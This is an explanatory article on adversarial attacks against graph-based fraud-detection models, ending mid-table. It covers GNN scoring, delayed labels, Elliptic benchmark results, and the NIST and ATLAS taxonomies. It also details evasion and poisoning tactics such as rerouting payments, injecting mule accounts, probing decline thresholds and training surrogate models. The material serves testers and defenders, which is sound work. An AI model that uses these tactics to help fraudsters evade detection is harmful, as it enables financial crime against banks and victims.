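# Data poisoning and evasion attacks on graph-based fraud and risk models

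## What is a graph-based risk model, and how does it learn?

A graph-based risk model is a program that estimates how likely an account, payment or claim is to be fraudulent, based partly on what that item is connected to. Banks use these models to look for money laundering and stolen cards, insurers use them to look for staged claims, and online platforms use them to look for fake sellers. An analyst can tell little from a week-old account with ordinary-looking payments, but the account looks much more suspicious if it shares a phone with six accounts that the bank has already closed.

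Fraudsters can mislead these models in two broad ways. In an evasion attack, they leave the trained model alone and change the inputs it scores, for instance by routing money differently. In a poisoning attack, they corrupt the data, labels or process the institution uses to train the model, so that the resulting model is wrong. Computer scientists study both under the name adversarial machine learning, whose abbreviation, AML, also stands for anti-money laundering. How well either attack works depends on how the model turns payments into a score and where its training examples come from.

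### From payments to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a transaction graph, the nodes are usually accounts, cards, devices or claims, and the edges are payments or shared attributes such as a postal address. *Graph neural networks for financial fraud detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than a hundred studies, describes several kinds of graph: accounts joined by transfers, people and companies joined by ownership or control, and accounts joined when the similarity of their devices and behaviour exceeds some threshold.

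The analyst also has to decide how to represent repeated payments from one account to another. A simple graph allows only one edge between the accounts, which loses the separate amounts and dates, while a multigraph gives each payment its own edge. The choice matters because repeated payments are common. In the anti-money-laundering datasets that Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, more than half of the connected account pairs had several payments between them, and those pairs accounted for over 91% of all payments.

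The model can score a node (should the bank freeze this account?), an edge (should it decline this payment?) or a whole group (do these thirty accounts form a ring?).

### One step of message passing

A graph neural network, or GNN, scores a node or edge by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. Each node i starts with a list of numbers, hᵢ, that describes it: the age of the account, its average payment and so on. One round of what the literature calls message passing then has two parts, which in slightly simplified notation are

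mᵢ = AGGREGATE( hⱼ for every neighbour j of i )

new hᵢ = UPDATE( hᵢ, mᵢ )

AGGREGATE reduces the neighbours' numbers to one summary, such as their mean, sum or maximum, which must not depend on the order of the neighbours. UPDATE combines that summary with the node's own numbers, using learned weights. After two rounds, a node's numbers carry information from two steps away. A final layer turns these numbers into a fraud score, and training adjusts the weights until the scores of labelled nodes are close to their labels.

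A toy version with one number per account and no learned weights shows the arithmetic. Give every account a suspicion value between 0 and 1, computed from its own behaviour, and let

score = ½ × own value + ½ × mean of the neighbours' values.

The bank scores each account by adding half its own value to half the mean of its neighbours' values, and flags any account that scores 0.6 or above. Account A has a value of 0.9, and its two neighbours have values of 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.75. A therefore scores 0.45 + 0.375 = 0.825, and the bank flags it. Real networks use many numbers per node and learn the weights instead of fixing them at one half. In both this example and real networks, a good part of the score (here 0.375 out of 0.825) comes from other accounts.

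The neighbours' part of the score helps only if a fraudster's neighbours look suspicious too, a tendency called homophily. Fraud often shows the opposite, heterophily. For example, a thief with a stolen card pays ordinary shops, and a scammer's counterparties are his victims. If account A has two honest neighbours with values of 0.1 each, its score drops to 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, under the threshold, although A has done nothing differently. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) describes this effect in Bitcoin data, where a fraudulent transaction's counterparties routinely include exchanges and other lawful services, and averaging pulls its numbers towards theirs. A learned network is more flexible than the toy model because it can give a node's own features and its neighbours' features different weights, and some fraud-specific GNNs filter out misleading neighbours before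 they average.

### Other ways to use the links

An institution can use the graph without a GNN. The simplest way is to compute graph features (such as the number of counterparties, the sum received in the last day, and the share of neighbours with earlier alerts) and add them as columns to an ordinary table. Boosted trees or a random forest can then score each row. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest averages the votes of many trees grown on random parts of the data. With either model, the graph affects the score only through the computed columns.

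Label propagation starts from accounts already known to be fraudulent or honest and spreads those labels along the edges. Each unlabelled account repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' values until the values settle. Belief propagation works with probabilities and adds a table of how often fraudsters link to other fraudsters and to honest accounts, so an analyst can specify heterophily by hand. Dense-subgraph search needs no labels. It looks for a group with far more internal edges than expected for its size, such as forty accounts that all pay the same five merchants. A common procedure repeatedly removes the least connected node and keeps whichever remaining group had the most edges per node.

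### Where the labels come from

Models trained on examples need labels that show which past cases were fraud, and these labels arrive after the event. For card payments, the usual label is the chargeback, in which the issuing bank initiates the return of money to the cardholder. As *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains, cardholders take time to notice the misuse and file a dispute. Other labels come from analysts who investigate alerts and from confirmed customer reports.

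Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay on a real card system. One hour after the first fraud on a card, operators had blocked 1% of the compromised cards, and after a day they had blocked 30%. Within a week to ten days they had blocked a large majority, but cardholders reported some frauds only weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label a blind period, and says that confirming a suspected fault in a risk system can still take six months or longer.

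Many transactions never get a true label. Investigators can check only a small share of alerts, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a payment without an alert gets a true label only if the customer complains, which some customers won't do because they rarely read their statements. A training set that treats every unreported payment as legitimate therefore mislabels some frauds. Labels are even harder to get for money laundering, because often no victim is watching the account. In Elliptic, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions that Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues released with *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* in 2019, 2% of the transactions are labeled illicit, 21% are labeled licit, and 77% have no label. *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company Elliptic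 can check those labels, because the release leaves out the list of real-world entities behind them.

The model's own decisions also make the next model's training data less reliable. Suppose a bank's model declines every payment above 500 euros from an account less than a week old. None of those payments goes through, so none produces a chargeback, and the bank never finds out which were legitimate. If the bank records the declined payments as fraud, the next model will learn the same rule, including its mistakes. If it leaves them out, the next training set will contain no large payments from new accounts, so the next model can't learn from it that such payments are risky.

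*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are merely late from labels whose arrival depends on the model's decisions. Performance figures are only out of date if the delay is independent of both the model and the label, but they are biased if the model's decision determines which labels arrive, and waiting longer will not correct that bias. An institution can recover some of the missing information by auditing a random sample of cases regardless of their score. Because the model learns from these labels, an adversary who can influence which ones arrive can also influence the next model.

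### Measuring detection when fraud is rare

If 100 of 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, a model that flags nobody is right 99.9% of the time. A model that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts is right 99.0% of the time, so the useless model has the higher accuracy.

Recall and precision describe the useful model better. Its recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are fraud, is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other, and PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A more familiar measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random fraud above a random honest case. It can be very high even when analysts get far too many false alarms, because wrongly flagging 1% of a very large honest population still means flagging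 many people.

A model that guesses at random has a PR-AUC of roughly the fraud rate, 0.001 in this example, so a PR-AUC that looks low can still be much better than chance. On more than 30 million real card transactions, Nguyen and colleagues got a PR-AUC of 0.163 from a random forest with raw features and 0.219 once they added summaries of each cardholder's recent payments. Because PR-AUC depends on the fraud rate, figures from datasets with different rates are not comparable. Much of the Bitcoin literature reports F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold.

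### How much does the graph add?

Anyone testing a GNN must choose whether the training graph includes the nodes to be scored, a choice that doesn't arise with a table of independent rows. In transductive learning, the graph includes these nodes during training. Their labels stay hidden, but their features and edges take part in message passing. In inductive learning, the network trains on one graph and then scores nodes that were absent from it. A platform that rescores a fixed set of accounts works transductively. A bank that trains in June and scores accounts opened in July works inductively, so a test that includes the July accounts in the training graph does not measure how the model will perform for the bank.

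In a single-author preprint, Maganti tested this on the Elliptic dataset, which has 203,769 nodes and 234,355 edges. Unusually, each node is a transaction, and an edge shows coins flowing from one transaction to the next. The data fall into 49 time steps about two weeks apart, with no edges between steps. Maganti trained on steps 1 to 34 (29,894 labelled transactions, 11.6% illicit) and tested on steps 35 to 49 (16,670 labelled transactions, 6.5% illicit). Under the strict-inductive protocol, message passing during training used only nodes from the first 34 steps, and the full graph was used only for scoring. The main results are averages over ten random seeds.

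| Model | Input | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 165 raw features | 0.821 | 0.934 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 165 raw features | 0.775 | 0.931 |
| Random forest, hybrid | raw features plus GraphSAGE embedding | 0.699 | 0.892 |
| GraphSAGE (GNN) | raw features and edges | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| GAT (GNN) | raw features and edges | 0.610 | 0.909 |
| Plain neural network | 165 raw features | 0.549 | 0.889 |
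| GCN (GNN) | raw features and edges | 0.503 | 0.882 |

The hybrid row is surprising because appending a network's embedding to the raw features made the random forest much worse. An embedding is the list of numbers, 256 of them here, that a trained network computes for each node just before its final score. Maganti repeated the test with an embedding from the same network with its edges removed, and got 0.680. So the edges added 0.018, and the damage came from adding an embedding of any kind. Maganti attributes this to 256 noisy columns crowding out the good ones. Overfitting seems at least as likely, because the networks reached an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on their training data but 0.55 to 0.70 on the test data. A forest trained on the same training nodes would rely far too heavily on the embedding.

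The random forest's lead over GNNs is older than the preprint suggests. In 2019, Weber and colleagues reported 0.788 for a random forest and 0.628 for a GCN that they said was trained inductively. Maganti's survey of earlier work lists the same forest at 0.64 and the same GCN as transductive. Weber and colleagues' hybrid scored 0.796, slightly better than the forest alone, so whether embeddings help appears to depend on how the models are built and trained.

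Other claims in the preprint are less well supported. GraphSAGE scored only 0.294 when trained transductively, which Maganti attributes to edges between the training and test periods, but Elliptic has no such edges. Normalisation layers, which rescale each node's numbers by averages over the whole graph, may be the cause. The result that randomly shuffled edges (0.380) do better than the real ones (0.290) probably also comes from transductive training, since GraphSAGE with real edges scored 0.689 under the strict protocol.

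The forest does not win on every measure. Its ROC AUC is almost the same as GraphSAGE's, so much of the F1 gap reflects where each model sets its threshold for flagging fraud. If a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm, GraphSAGE's errors cost less in total than the forest's, but so do those of the plain neural network that ignores edges.

Links between transactions are still useful, and the "raw" features already contain much information about them. Of the 165 columns, 71 summarise a transaction's immediate neighbours. Šafář and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the dataset, found that only the first 21 of the 94 supposedly local features describe the transaction itself, while the others summarise the history of the addresses involved. In the 2019 experiments, adding the neighbour summaries alone raised the random forest's score from 0.694 to 0.788. The strict-inductive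 study compares graph information computed in advance with graph information that a network learns to extract, and on Elliptic the learned kind adds little.

Even the 0.821 calls for caution, because Šafář and colleagues also found that Elliptic's makers computed the address histories at a date well after the test period, so every model in the table had some information from the future. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, studied a sister dataset that labels addresses. A random forest's F1 there fell from 0.846 to 0.257 when they put training and test data in time order, then rose to 0.291 when they also closed the leak in the features. That is about level with plain logistic regression, at 0.285. The task is different, so these figures do not carry over to Elliptic, but they give reason to question high scores on this family of data.

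At step 43, a dark market closed and every model's performance collapsed. Maganti attributes this to the fraud rate, which fell to 0.3% by step 46. But by step 49 the rate was back at 11.8%, and the GraphSAGE run with results for each step still caught only 4% of the illicit transactions. The new fraud was probably of a different kind. Weber and colleagues had found that even a random forest retrained after every step could not reliably catch it. Anyone testing an attack on these data has to separate its effect from this decline, which happened without an attacker.

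Elliptic is also an unusual graph. Its nodes have 2.3 neighbours on average, no two neighbours of a node are connected to each other, and the edges carry no amounts or dates, so Maganti limits the conclusion to this dataset. A GNN may well help more on bank data with many repeated, dated payments. A bank that chooses trees instead is still exposed to attacks through the graph, because a fraudster who reroutes payments also changes the neighbour summaries in the table the trees use.

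## How are attacks on these models classified?

Researchers classify attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what he can change and how much he knows. They make these distinctions because different attacks can produce the same error. A fraudulent account may get a low score because its owner rerouted some payments, or because a supplier tampered with the model before the bank bought it, and the bank would have to look for the cause in different places.

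In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It covers predictive AI, which assigns labels or scores, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. Fraud and risk models are predictive AI.

### Stage, goal, capability and knowledge

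During training, an attacker can corrupt the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. After deployment the parameters are fixed, so the attacker can only manipulate the inputs the model scores or use the outputs it returns.

NIST takes its three attacker goals from computer security. An integrity attack makes the model produce the wrong predictions the attacker wants, such as a low risk score for one mule account (an account whose holder passes on stolen money for someone else). An availability attack stops other people from using the system properly, for instance by corrupting a fraud model so that it raises too many false alarms for analysts to keep using it. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. NIST uses this term even when the information isn't personal data, such as a bank's decline threshold.

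The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs at scoring time. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see the model's outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. A fraudster who opens accounts is often in this position, because the bank's analysts label the accounts.

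In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. Few fraudsters know this much, but testers use white-box attacks to find out how badly a model can fail. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues single out the gray-box assumption that the attacker knows which features the institution computes as important in finance. A former fraud analyst might know the features but none of the model's parameters. An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability, since a current analyst may be able to read all the parameters without being able to change them.

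### The main classes of attack

Much of the early work on evasion used images, where the change can be too small for a person to see. Payments have no obvious equivalent. In their survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018, later revised), Sun, Dou and colleagues found no clear discussion of how much an attacker should be allowed to change a graph.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to disrupt. Availability poisoning degrades the model on nearly all inputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider it usually detectable, because measures such as precision and recall fall sharply. However, a bank that waits weeks for its labels would detect the attack weeks late. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen cases, so average performance barely changes. A variant, subpopulation poisoning, affects all cases that share certain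 features, such as new accounts opened from one town.

Backdoor poisoning trains the model to misclassify inputs that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker normally needs control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later inputs, to add it to the ones he wants misclassified.

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly. This can happen when a bank buys a finished model from a supplier. It can also happen in federated learning, where several institutions train one model together by sending parameter updates to a central server without sharing their data. A dishonest participant can send a harmful update.

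Poisoning also varies in what the attacker corrupts. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, distinguishes changes to labels, changes to features and the insertion of whole records. The simplest is label flipping, where the attacker causes an example to be mislabelled. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot control the labels and can only manipulate the examples. NIST regards this as the more realistic assumption when someone else does the labelling.

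Most privacy attacks concern the training data. Membership inference, for example, reveals whether it included a particular person's record. Model extraction is likely to be more useful to a fraudster. He queries the model, records its outputs and uses them to train a copy, called a surrogate model, on which he can test evasion attacks in private. Exact extraction is impossible, according to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but he doesn't need an exact copy, because an input that evades one model often evades another trained for the same task.

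### Distinctions that matter in a graph

Vassilev and colleagues present their taxonomy as independent of data type, though the common types they list include images, text and tables but not graphs. Graph researchers need some further distinctions because an attacker can change one account's score by altering something else in the graph, whereas in an ordinary table, the attacker changes the model's answer for a row by changing that row.

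A graph modification attack adds, removes or reroutes edges among existing nodes, or alters their features. A graph injection attack adds new nodes with their own features and edges. Either may be direct, changing the target's own features or edges, or indirect, changing only the target's neighbours or nodes further away.

The toy model from the previous section illustrates these differences. Account A, with a value of 0.9 and neighbours at 0.8 and 0.7, scored 0.825, above the threshold of 0.6. Each of the following changes lowers A's score below the threshold.

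| Change | Type | A's new score |
|---|---|---|
| A pays five existing accounts, each with a value of 0.1 | Modification of structure, direct | 0.593 |
| Five new accounts, each with a value of 0.1, pay A | Injection, direct | 0.593 |
| A behaves less suspiciously, and its own value falls to 0.4 | Modification of features, direct | 0.575 |
| A's neighbours do so instead, and their values fall to 0.3 and 0.2 | Modification of features, indirect | 0.575 |

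In the last row, A has done nothing. In a model with two rounds of message passing, the change could be two steps away from A.

The toy model also holds A's own value fixed when A makes new payments. In a bank's data, each payment changes the account's totals, average amount and number of counterparties, so an attack on structure is nearly always an attack on features too.

Sun and colleagues discussed injection attacks only briefly, and they criticized one for having to break the graph's structure by adding nodes. That objection matters little in fraud detection, because a bank's graph gains new accounts every day.

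Graph attacks also differ in whether they target one node or many, but sources use conflicting terms for this. Sun and colleagues call an attack on chosen targets an integrity attack and an attack on overall performance an availability attack, whether it happens during training or afterwards. NIST classifies evasion only as an integrity attack. If someone adds edges that make a trained model less accurate on every account, Sun and colleagues would call this an availability attack, but it fits none of NIST's availability classes. Comparing papers from the two traditions therefore requires checking which meaning applies.

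### Six cases

Real conduct is rarely labeled as a particular type of attack, so the table lists some examples with the closest NIST class for each. Some of the choices are debatable.

| Case | What the attacker controls | NIST class | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief makes a small test purchase with a stolen card, and nobody disputes it | A training example, without its label | Clean-label poisoning | New edge |
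| A launderer sends money through an existing account instead of directly | Inputs at scoring time | Evasion | Modification |
| A customer disputes a genuine payment | A training label | Label flipping | Usually none |
| A fraud ring opens a new mule account | Inputs at scoring time | Evasion | Injection |
| A supplier's engineer hides a rule in a model that a bank buys | The model or its code | Supply-chain model poisoning | None |
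| Someone varies payment amounts to find where declines begin | Queries | Model extraction | New edges, as a by-product |

The test purchase counts as poisoning only if the bank trains on it. If the bank treats unreported payments as legitimate, it adds the fraud to its training data with the wrong label. The term "clean-label" fits, even though the label is false, because the thief supplied only the example and the bank's own process supplied the label. If the thief had used his own card, he could also have controlled the label by choosing whether to dispute the payment.

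The rerouted transfer and the new mule account are both evasion, because they change the model's inputs but not its parameters. They differ in whether the extra account already existed. A ring that recruits a student with a five-year-old account is modifying the existing graph, even though the account is new to the ring. The ring also gains the account's history of legitimate activity.

A customer who falsely disputes a payment probably just wants his money back, and one such dispute will hardly affect a model. But a competitor who organises hundreds of them against one shop is attempting targeted poisoning. If the model uses a shop's past chargebacks as a feature, the disputes also raise the shop's risk score immediately, before any retraining. This immediate effect counts as evasion under NIST's definition, which covers any wrong answer that the attacker chooses, including a high score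 for an honest shop.

An attacker can tamper with the vendor's model without access to the bank's data, so the bank won't find the attack by searching its own records for strange examples. If the hidden rule in the model responds to a trigger, the attack is also a backdoor, and someone still has to send a payment containing the trigger to activate it.

An attacker probing for the decline threshold has query access and sees only whether each payment goes through. NIST calls this the decision-based setting; in the score-based setting, the attacker also sees the model's confidence. The attacker's goal falls under privacy because it is to learn something about the model, but finding one threshold is a very weak form of extraction and most likely preparation for an evasion attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For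 a card fraudster, each query would be an attempted payment, and a card is unlikely to stay open after several hundred declines.

### One action, two classes

The line between poisoning and evasion is less clear in a graph than these cases suggest. Sun and colleagues cover both with one formula. In simplified notation, the attacker chooses a changed graph Ĝ to

maximise Σ loss( f(i, Ĝ; θ*), yᵢ )

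where θ* is the set of parameters that minimises Σ loss( f(j, G′; θ), yⱼ ).

Here f is the model, yᵢ is the correct label of node i, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The upper line describes scoring, which always uses the changed graph Ĝ. The lower line describes ordinary training on some graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the original graph and poisoning if G′ is Ĝ. A budget limits how far Ĝ may differ from the original.

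By this definition, an attack is poisoning if the institution trained on a graph that already contained the attacker's edges, even if every training label is correct. This happens routinely in transductive learning, where the accounts to be scored are part of the training graph. Most of the attacks that Sun and colleagues reviewed were of this kind, so a reader who associates poisoning with false labels can easily misunderstand them.

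A single new edge changes the average value of an account's neighbours and, if the model is trained on the changed graph, can also change the model's weights. Suppose account A in the toy example adds an edge to an honest account with a value of 0.1. The mean value of A's neighbours falls from 0.75 to 0.533, and A's score falls from 0.825 to 0.717. Now suppose the model learns its weights, and training on the changed graph moves them from 0.5 each to 0.3 for an account's own value and 0.7 for its neighbours' mean. A's score then falls to 0.643. One edge would be unlikely to move the weights this much in a large graph, but many edges might.

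The total drop is about 0.18. The edge with the old weights accounts for 0.11 of it, and the new weights on the old graph account for 0.03. The remaining 0.04 comes from the combination, because the new weights give the edge more influence. A tester can separate the effects on a real model the same way by scoring the changed graph with the old parameters and the original graph with the new ones.

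Evasion and poisoning are distinct when a bank trains a model in June and uses it to score new accounts in July, but only until the bank retrains. If a rerouted payment escapes detection in July and the bank treats unreported payments as legitimate, the August training set will include that payment as an example of honest behaviour. The same payment then evades the June model and poisons the August one. If investigators catch the payment before the bank retrains, it becomes a correctly labelled example of fraud that helps train the August model.

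Zeng and colleagues criticise general taxonomies for leaving out this kind of continual retraining. They group training with updating and add a third stage for operation, monitoring and feedback. But the attacks they place in that third stage are prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a language model reads) and deepfakes that defeat identity checks. They still classify manipulation through repeated retraining as ordinary data poisoning, rather than giving it its own class. The practical solution is to classify each effect separately and record which version of the model it applies to.

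### When does camouflage count as an attack on the model?

Criminals disguised their payments long before banks used machine learning. A launderer who splits a deposit to stay under a reporting limit may also lower the risk score a GNN gives him, even if he has never heard of GNNs.

The launderer's ignorance of the system doesn't rule out an attack, because NIST allows for black-box attackers who know nothing about the system. His purpose might rule one out, since NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference with the AI system, and he was trying to avoid a reporting rule. However, the real-world evasion attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe include one by a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past face recognition. They evidently count crude disguises as evasion, at least when used against an automated check.

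Sun and colleagues' formula describes an attack as a change from one graph to another, which suggests that a disguise should count as an attack only if there is an undisguised version of the same fraud to compare it with. If a ring could move the same 50,000 euros directly or through a chain of accounts, and only the direct route would raise an alert, the chain evaded detection, whatever the ring intended. Counting every successful disguise would be too broad, because every fraud the model missed would then be an attack, and the attack success rate would equal the model's ordinary miss rate.

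Testers can make this comparison because they design both versions. Investigators usually see only the disguised one, so they have to look for signs that the fraudster is adapting to the system. Payments that cluster just below a decline limit, and move when the bank moves the limit, are good evidence of this adaptation, but they don't prove an attack on a learned model, because the limit may belong to a simple rule that runs alongside it.

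Intent makes no difference to the bank's training data. The thief only wanted to know whether the stolen card worked, but the bank still has a mislabelled example.

### How MITRE ATLAS differs

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a different kind of scheme called ATLAS. MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques, drawn from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, and a technique is how they do it. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks.

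*MITRE ATLAS*, by the training provider CyberDefenders, explains that two of the tactics deal specifically with AI. AI Model Access covers ways to access a model, from using a public interface to having its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a surrogate model or building a backdoor.

Suppose the person who probed the decline threshold then copies the model and uses the copy to reroute his payments. NIST would classify this as model extraction followed by evasion. An analyst using ATLAS would record three steps in sequence: gaining access through queries, training a copy on the answers, and using the copy to make adversarial data. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, reproduces ATLAS text that describes this use of repeated queries. ATLAS can be less detailed than NIST about the learning process, though. In an older version, MITRE describes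 the technique "Poison Training Data" as covering changes to the data or to its labels, a difference that NIST treats as a separate question of the attacker's capability.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades are useful for graph attacks because a technique that works on a public dataset may never have worked against a bank.

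The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly, so citations should give the release. It had 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, and 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques by the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that releases are now monthly and that contributors include JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Lloyds. It also describes expanded coverage of language models and AI agents, which is of little use to someone testing a transaction graph.

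NIST's taxonomy is a common vocabulary for standards and research. Its main use for a bank is to make assumptions explicit, because a claim that a model resists attack means little until someone states what the attacker knew and could change. MITRE intends ATLAS for threat assessments, internal red teaming and incident reports, where the order of events matters more.

Much of what fraudsters do fits neither scheme because it doesn't involve attacking a model. In April 2026 MITRE released a separate Fight Fraud Framework, which Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe as a knowledge base of fraudsters' behaviour in cyber-based fraud, initially focused on banks. A fraud ring's use of stolen identities and its method of cashing out belong in this framework, even if the same case also has an ATLAS entry for how the ring got past the model.

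## What can a fraudster change, and at what cost?

A fraudster can change only what he controls, such as the payments he sends, the device he uses and the details he types into a form. His changes must also produce records that the bank's systems will accept. An attack that meets both conditions is called feasible. Even a feasible attack may not be worth making, because many changes take time or money. Much of the research on evasion leaves out these limits because its methods come from work on images.

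### Why the image model fits fraud badly

Image researchers keep an attacker's changes too small to see by limiting how far each pixel may move. In simplified notation, the attacker chooses a changed input x′ to

maximise loss( f(x′), y ), subject to |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for every number k in the input.

Here ε is the attack budget, and f and y are again the model and the correct label. To apply the same method to a bank's table, researchers usually divide each column by its standard deviation, so that one budget covers them all. Suppose the standard deviation is 200 euros for payments and one year for account age. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can change a payment by up to 20 euros and an account's age by up to about five weeks. Changing the payment may cost him nothing, but to make the account five weeks older he has to wait five weeks. The budget also rules out changing the payment by 500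 euros, which a real fraudster is free to do.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, object that "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for tabular data. It is unclear, for example, whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. A fraudster who can get $2,000 past the model instead of $200 also doesn't care whether the difference is visible.

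Unlike the pixels in an image, the columns of a bank's table often can't vary independently of each other. Models commonly receive a category such as card brand as several columns, with a 1 for the actual brand and a 0 for each of the others (a one-hot encoding). An attack that nudges every number can produce a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, which no payment system would accept. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 38 of 53 studies enforced structural rules such as allowed ranges and valid categories, and 33 considered which fields an attacker could change. Only 13 covered both, along with relationships between fields.

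*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats transaction frequencies, merchant categories, device data and self-reported income as fields an attacker can change, and date of birth and account age as fixed. But account age is fixed only for a given account, and a fraudster can use a different one. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* that a newly registered payment account sells for roughly $21 and one about six months old for around $42, so an extra six months of account age costs about $21.

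### From wanted features to real payments

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two spaces an attacker can search. Feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. Problem space contains the real objects those numbers describe, which were Android apps in the paper's experiments and would be accounts and payments in a bank. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z).

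Searching feature space is easier than searching over real objects, because the model's gradient shows which feature values to change and in which direction. The attacker then has to find a real object with the values he wants, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many objects may share the same feature values, and some combinations of values match no object.

Suppose a fraud ring wants to move 1,000 euros out of an account in two payments of 500. The bank's model uses the number of payments (2), their total (1,000) and their mean (500), and the account would escape detection if the mean were 100 and the other two features stayed the same. No set of payments has these features, because two payments with a mean of 100 add up to only 200. The ring could send ten payments of 100 instead, but this would raise the number of payments to 10. Or it could keep the two large payments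 and add nine purchases of 10 euros each. This would lower the mean to about 99, but it would also raise the number of payments to 11 and the total to 1,090.

Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If the attacker wanted to change the features by δ, the real object he ends up with has

φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. They can help or hurt him. Ten payments in one day might raise the ring's score by more than the lower mean reduces it. In a transaction graph, the payments also change the recipients' features and the averages over their neighbours, so some of the side effects fall on accounts that the ring may not own.

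Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs a problem-space attack should specify four constraints, which carry over to payments fairly easily:

- **Available changes.** A ring can send new payments but can't delete old ones.
- **Preserved purpose.** The money still has to reach the ring.
- **Plausibility.** The payments should look normal to an investigator who checks them by hand.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** If the bank adds up each day's payments to the same recipient before scoring them, splitting one payment into ten achieves nothing.

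They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. The converse doesn't hold in general, but it does if the attacker can also set every feature to any permitted value. Pixels roughly meet this condition, but payments rarely do. A successful feature-space attack therefore reveals a weakness in the model, but someone still has to find payments that exploit it, for instance by synthesising valid Ethereum transactions.

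### Putting the rules inside the attack

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the handling of these constraints affects how a model is evaluated. They used four public tables: anonymised card payments (0.17% fraud), online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition (3.5% fraud), loans from Lending Club (20% defaults) and simulated card payments called Sparkov (0.6% fraud). A default isn't necessarily fraud, but the Lending Club data have clear rules that link the fields. On each table they trained a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression.

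The main attack, CAPGD, is white-box and follows the neural network's gradient, here for ten steps. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), it improves on earlier gradient attacks by adapting its step size and using momentum. It could change each processed number by at most 0.1. The attack was run under four protocols.

| Protocol | Rules |
|---|---|
| A | The attack may change any number within the budget, and every result counts |
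| B | The attack is the same, but the testers discard invalid records afterwards |
| C1 | The attack repairs the record after every step |
| C2 | As C1, but the attack may change only the fields on a list (a "mask") |

For Lending Club, the repair in C1 uses the formula for a loan's monthly instalment:

instalment = P · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ( (1 + r)ᵗ − 1 ),

where P is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose one step of the attack lowers the loan to 9,500 and the instalment to 310. The formula gives 315.54 for a loan of 9,500, so the record contradicts itself. If the record still had this fault when the attack finished, protocol B would discard it. Under C1, the attack replaces 310 with 315.54 straight away and takes its next step from a consistent record.

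The table gives results for the undefended neural network, averaged over three runs. A "valid flip" is a record that satisfies all the rules and for which the attack changed the model's prediction. Changes in either direction count, including when the model starts flagging an honest payment.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C2 | Valid flips, B | Valid flips, C1 | Valid flips, C2 |
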